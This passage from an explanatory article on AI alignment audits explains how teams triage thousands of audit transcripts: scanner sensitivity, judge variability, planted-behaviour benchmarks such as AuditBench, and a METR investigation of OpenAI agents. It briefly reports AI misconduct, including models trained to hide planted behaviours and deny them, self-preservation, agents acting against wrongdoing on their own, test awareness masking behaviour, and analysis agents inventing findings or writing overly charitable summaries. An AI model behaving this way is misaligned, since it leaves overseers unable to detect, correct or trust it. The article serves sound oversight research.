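Flaws were rare, so a random sample would have contained too few. The researchers aimed to have people grade 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark, and then weighted the results. In a made-up example, a scanner flags 100 of 1,000 transcripts. People read 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts, and find 20 flaws in the first group and one in the second. Each flagged transcript they read represents four, and each unflagged one represents 36, so the estimate is 80 flaws caught and 36 missed. The scanner's sensitivity, the share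 of flaws it flags, is 80/116, or 69 per cent.

A single unflagged transcript can change the sensitivity estimate a lot. If the reader had found no flaws among those 25, the estimate would be 100 per cent, and if they had found two, 53 per cent. This is why published figures for sensitivity often have wide ranges. Mohl and colleagues wanted about 100 confirmed flaws for a usable estimate of each scanner and found that hard to reach. At a rate of one flaw in ten transcripts, finding 100 flaws without the oversampling would mean reading about 1,000 transcripts.

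The table shows their results with GPT-5.4 as the scanner. The share of flags that were real is an approximation derived from their published F1-scores. Weighted kappa measures agreement on the four-point scale, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Flaw | Transcripts graded | Sensitivity | Flags that were real | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent could guess the answer | 79 | 93% | 60% | 0.75 |
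| An agent could find the answer | 333 | 70% | 40% | 0.40 |
| A tool failed | 167 | 74% | 15% | 0.33 |
| The answer format was unclear | 163 | 25% | 40% | 0.74 |

The last row shows why reporting only an agreement score can mislead. The scanner missed three quarters of the real cases despite a seemingly good kappa of 0.74, probably because it often gave a 1 where a person gave a 2. Kappa barely penalises a one-point difference, but this one determines whether anyone opens the transcript.

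Claude Sonnet 4.6 made different mistakes from GPT-5.4, and flagging a transcript if either model flagged it raised the sensitivity for unclear formats to 61 per cent. Sonnet found only 17 per cent of the tool-failure cases. Many commands fail during normal work, and the scanner had no information about which failures the designers had intended. The scanners also flagged nearly every transcript from a hacking test, probably because its tasks require an agent to look for information it isn't supposed to have. An audit judge could make the same mistake when the seed instruction calls for a villain in a story.

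These numbers are limited evidence about alignment audits for two reasons. The scanners looked for flaws in tests, and such flaws are often more concrete than deception or flattery. The people who graded the final set could also see the scanners' output, which probably biased their grades towards it.

Anthropic reports that when Petri's judge scored the same transcripts twice using the same model, the two sets of scores typically had a correlation between 0.75 and 0.85. Even with correlations this high, the top of a ranked list is unstable. If scores followed a bell curve with a correlation of 0.8, only about half of the 60 highest-scoring transcripts out of 1,700 would be in the top 60 again after a second scoring. Anthropic sees some benefit in this variation, since a judge that always gave the same scores would always underrate the same transcripts.

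Judges also differ. OpenAI's o4-mini tended to give either a 1 or a 10 and underrated worrying transcripts, so Anthropic advises against using it alone. GPT-5 gave three OpenAI models milder scores than the other judges did. Using judges from several companies reduces this problem, but they can still all miss the same things. Anthropic recommends that people read a representative sample of transcripts to learn how the judge behaves.

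There is less evidence on summaries. Huang and colleagues' annotators accepted nine in ten descriptions of agent failures, but those failures came from tasks rather than audits. A test with planted behaviours, described below, shows that readers can also draw the wrong conclusion from a correct summary.

### Why a mild transcript can matter

A severity score has the same weakness as an exploitability rating because both describe a single run. A judge will probably give a low score when the target falsely claims to have checked a shopping list, and will give a high score when it falsely claims to have checked a drug dose, although the tendency may be the same in both runs.

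In Anthropic's experiments on whistleblowing, models that expected to report to a user usually told that user about the wrongdoing they found. Models working alone towards a goal that conflicted with the wrongdoing were much more likely to act against it themselves. A judge would have little reason to flag the first kind of transcript, even though a small change of role produced the second kind.

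Scores can also be too low when the target model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic expects its figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to slightly understate behaviours such as self-preservation, which mostly appear in extreme or implausible scenarios.

For crashes, tools such as Evocatio and SyzScope search for more serious effects of the same bug. Audits can similarly rerun the scene from a mild transcript with higher stakes, more powerful tools or less supervision. Zou and colleagues measured how often such a search turns up something serious for kernel bugs, but nobody has yet done so for audits. Until someone does, it makes sense to apply the rules for safely using exploitability ratings to judge scores too.

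### Tests with planted behaviours

Without a patch to test a group of transcripts, researchers can instead train a model to have a chosen behaviour and then test whether an audit finds it.

In 2025, Anthropic tested three kinds of auditing agent this way:

- An investigator tried to discover a hidden goal. It succeeded in 13 per cent of attempts under realistic conditions, often because it stuck to an early guess. When another agent pooled the findings of many investigators, the rate rose to 42 per cent.
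- An evaluation agent built tests for a behaviour that a person had described. In 88 per cent of attempts, the test could distinguish models with the behaviour from models without it.
- A red-teaming agent held many conversations without knowing what to look for, and brought 7 of 10 planted behaviours to light.

Pooling helps because different investigators make different guesses. If each independent attempt had a 13 per cent chance of success, four attempts would have a 43 per cent chance of including at least one success, and ten would have a 75 per cent chance. But someone would still have to triage the answers to find the right one.

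The red-teaming agent's result also depends on people, because it produces many transcripts that might be worrying and a person must review them. Finding 7 of 10 behaviours therefore means that the transcripts contained evidence of those seven, and a team limited to 60 readings might find fewer. Anthropic developed the investigator on the same hidden goal it was tested on, so the figures of 13 and 42 per cent may be too high for other models.

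*AuditBench*, a newer benchmark, comes close to testing the rule of reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used two methods to train models to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, made-up citations or a secret preference for Russia's interests. They then trained the models in two ways not to admit the behaviour, which gave 56 models. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times. It could make ten guesses per run, and a run succeeded if any guess was right.

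The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with an ordinary chat interface, but in only 30.9 per cent when it also received Petri transcripts. To select these transcripts, Sheshadri and colleagues ran 106 seed instructions on each model and kept the 50 transcripts with the highest combined scores for "concerning" and "bizarre".

The average hides large differences between behaviours:

| Planted behaviour | Successes with chat only, out of 64 | With the 50 top transcripts |
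|---|---|---|
| Agrees with users even when they are wrong | 17 | 41 |
| Withholds information if a user might harm animals | 60 | 37 |

The transcripts helped with a behaviour that develops over several messages, but they also distracted the investigator. After reading the summaries, it asked the target about a third as many questions, and in half of these runs it used its questions to test ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. In one case, the summaries correctly described a model that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the investigator took this for flattery and missed the planted behaviour.

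The ranking can't be blamed for all of this. The seed instructions mostly created opportunities for sabotage, so many of the planted behaviours may never have appeared in the 106 transcripts. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't compare the top 50 with a random 50, and a person might have read the transcripts more critically than a small model. Still, people who read the most alarming transcripts first could also end up looking for more like them.

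Success also depended on how the model was trained. Averaged over all the tools tested, investigators succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. A team that tests its triage on only one type of planted model could therefore get a very misleading result. Tendencies that arise by accident in ordinary training may be even harder to find, because they could be less narrow and less distinct.

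Both tests measured whether an agent can name a behaviour, but a team can also use the same models to check a grouping. It would audit several models with planted behaviours, mix the transcripts and hide which model produced each one. Transcripts that show the same planted behaviour should end up in one group, so the team can calculate purity, inverse purity and the number of surviving behaviours, as it would for labelled crashes. It should first remove transcripts in which the planted behaviour never appears, since no grouping could place those correctly.

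Planted cases are also useful for developing a judge. Mohl and colleagues found so few natural flaws that they altered tasks and prompts to create more. They used the planted flaws only to improve the scanners and left them out of the final scores, because they may be easier to spot than natural ones.

### Two readers and one changed detail

Planted models don't show whether the groups from a real audit are right. To check this, a team can ask two people to label the same transcripts without seeing each other's labels or the judge's score. UK AISI recommends several annotators when a label is subjective, such as whether an answer was harmful.

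The share of labels on which readers agree can be misleading if misbehaviour is rare. Suppose two readers each mark 10 of 100 transcripts and agree on 90 of the 100. If they had marked transcripts at random, they would still have agreed on 82. Kappa corrects for this:

```
kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44
```

In this example, the readers agree on only five of the transcripts that either of them marked. If people agree this rarely, a judge can't meaningfully agree with them, so the team should first define the behaviour more clearly.

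Readers can check the groups by judging whether pairs of transcripts show the same tendency. In half of the pairs, both transcripts should come from the same group, and in the other half, they should come from two similar groups. Many "no" answers in the first half suggest that the grouping undercounts tendencies, and many "yes" answers in the second half suggest that it overcounts them. Readers need to see the transcripts, not just summaries, because a wrongly grouped pair would look right if its summaries were identical.

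People can still agree on the wrong cause, and a rerun can test for that. After reading transcripts from one model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's researchers suspected that dramatic hints, such as a note that a regulator mustn't find out, influenced whistleblowing in addition to the three influences described earlier. When they reran the scenes on several models, the hint had a measurable effect only on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1. Grouping transcripts by that hint would therefore have been useful only for those two models.

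Each version of the scene needs many runs. If a behaviour appears in 8 of 10 runs with the suspected trigger and 3 of 10 without it, a difference that large would occur by chance about 7 per cent of the time. The team should also confirm that the auditor kept everything else the same, or give it a fixed script.

### What companies and investigators do

Anthropic's alignment assessments show how much there can be to read. For Claude 4, the company's red-teaming agent held hundreds of conversations in parallel. People found several notable behaviours this way and described them in the system card, the document that accompanies a new model. When Anthropic assessed OpenAI's models in 2025, a similar agent produced thousands of simulated conversations, and Anthropic calls this the most labour-intensive part of the work. To judge the triage, a reader needs to know how many conversations the agent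 produced, how many a model filtered out and how many a person read.

An investigation from August 2026 provides more of this detail. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three outside researchers examined the records of about 1,200 OpenAI agents after a security incident. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models. The researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They sorted these as follows:

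1. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, searched every part of every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, one at a time.
2. For each part, it listed the most relevant entries, with an explanation, a subcategory where one applied, and a rating from 1 to 5.
3. For each kind of behaviour, an analysis agent read the highest-rated entries and a random selection that included some from every subcategory.
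4. The agent wrote up its conclusions and the most noteworthy cases.
5. The researchers read parts of these documents, checked selected passages in the transcripts and also read some random ones.

Step 3 combines three of the rules from the budget of 60: highest score, some from each group, and a random sample. But it drew the random sample only from what the search had already listed, so the sample couldn't show what the search had missed. One early search missed a behaviour completely, and a later search designed for it found at least 96 cases. Searches also produced false alarms, which made up between four and seven of ten hits in one search.

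The researchers used a better random sample to check whether they had the right transcripts. The agents had written messages to a shared log, which OpenAI had saved separately. METR drew 100 random messages from the log and searched the transcripts for the agents that wrote them. In the final set of transcripts, analysis agents found the exact action that wrote 93 of the messages, and probably the agent that wrote another six. With one message unmatched, the share of messages whose transcripts are missing could still be almost 5 per cent.

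An earlier version of this check changed the investigation. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected with a list of search terms. Of 15 relevant messages in a random sample, METR could trace only three to these transcripts, and a more thorough search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI then checked about 300 relevant messages and traced 25 per cent of them. It later provided about 1,200 transcripts selected by a simpler search, some of which METR already had. Reading the first set carefully would not have revealed that most of the activity was missing.

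Using models to analyze the transcripts still left people with more to read than they had time for. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and for three of the twelve searches, the researchers had no time to read much of the final analysis. The work cost about $400,000 in computing credits. METR reports that the agents made mistakes that people didn't notice for some time. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

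METR also found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which made its summaries too charitable. About 5 per cent of the agents investigated ran on the same model. The researchers saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. A team in this position could have another company's model repeat part of the analysis, and then the team could read the cases where the two models disagree.

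Models can help people read each transcript faster without choosing which transcripts they read. Anthropic found that highlighting the judge's citations greatly sped up reading, and the links in *Transect* should similarly help with long runs. Some scanners also mark uncertain cases. For example, the test-awareness scanner that Dubois and colleagues released can return "unsure", and it makes sense to spend some of the human reading time on those transcripts.

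### What an audit report should disclose

Readers of an audit report can judge its triage only if they know what happened to the transcripts that nobody read. The report should include:

- **The numbers at each stage:** how many transcripts the auditors produced, how many the judge flagged and at what threshold, how many people read in full, and how many they read only in part or as a summary.
- **The reading rule:** how the team chose those transcripts, and whether it changed the rule after seeing the first results.
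- **The random sample:** how many unflagged transcripts people read, what they found, and the highest rate of missed cases that this result allows.
- **The judge:** the model and version, its instructions, whether it belongs to the same family as the target, and its sensitivity compared with human labels. The report should state whether the people saw the judge's score first.
- **The groups:** the rule for counting one finding, the number of transcripts and seed instructions in each group, and how two readers' labels compared.
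- **Failed audits:** how many transcripts the team excluded because the auditor or a simulated tool was at fault.
- **Unfinished work:** which searches or groups nobody had time to examine.

For the invented round, the central part could be short: "The auditors produced 1,700 transcripts, and the judge flagged 102. We read 22 of these, chosen from nine groups, and 38 random transcripts from the other 1,598. One of the 38 showed a behaviour that the judge doesn't score. We therefore estimate that about 3 per cent of unflagged transcripts contain missed behaviour, but the share could be anywhere from 0.1 to 14 per cent." The wide range is a reason for the next team to spend more of its hours on unflagged transcripts.
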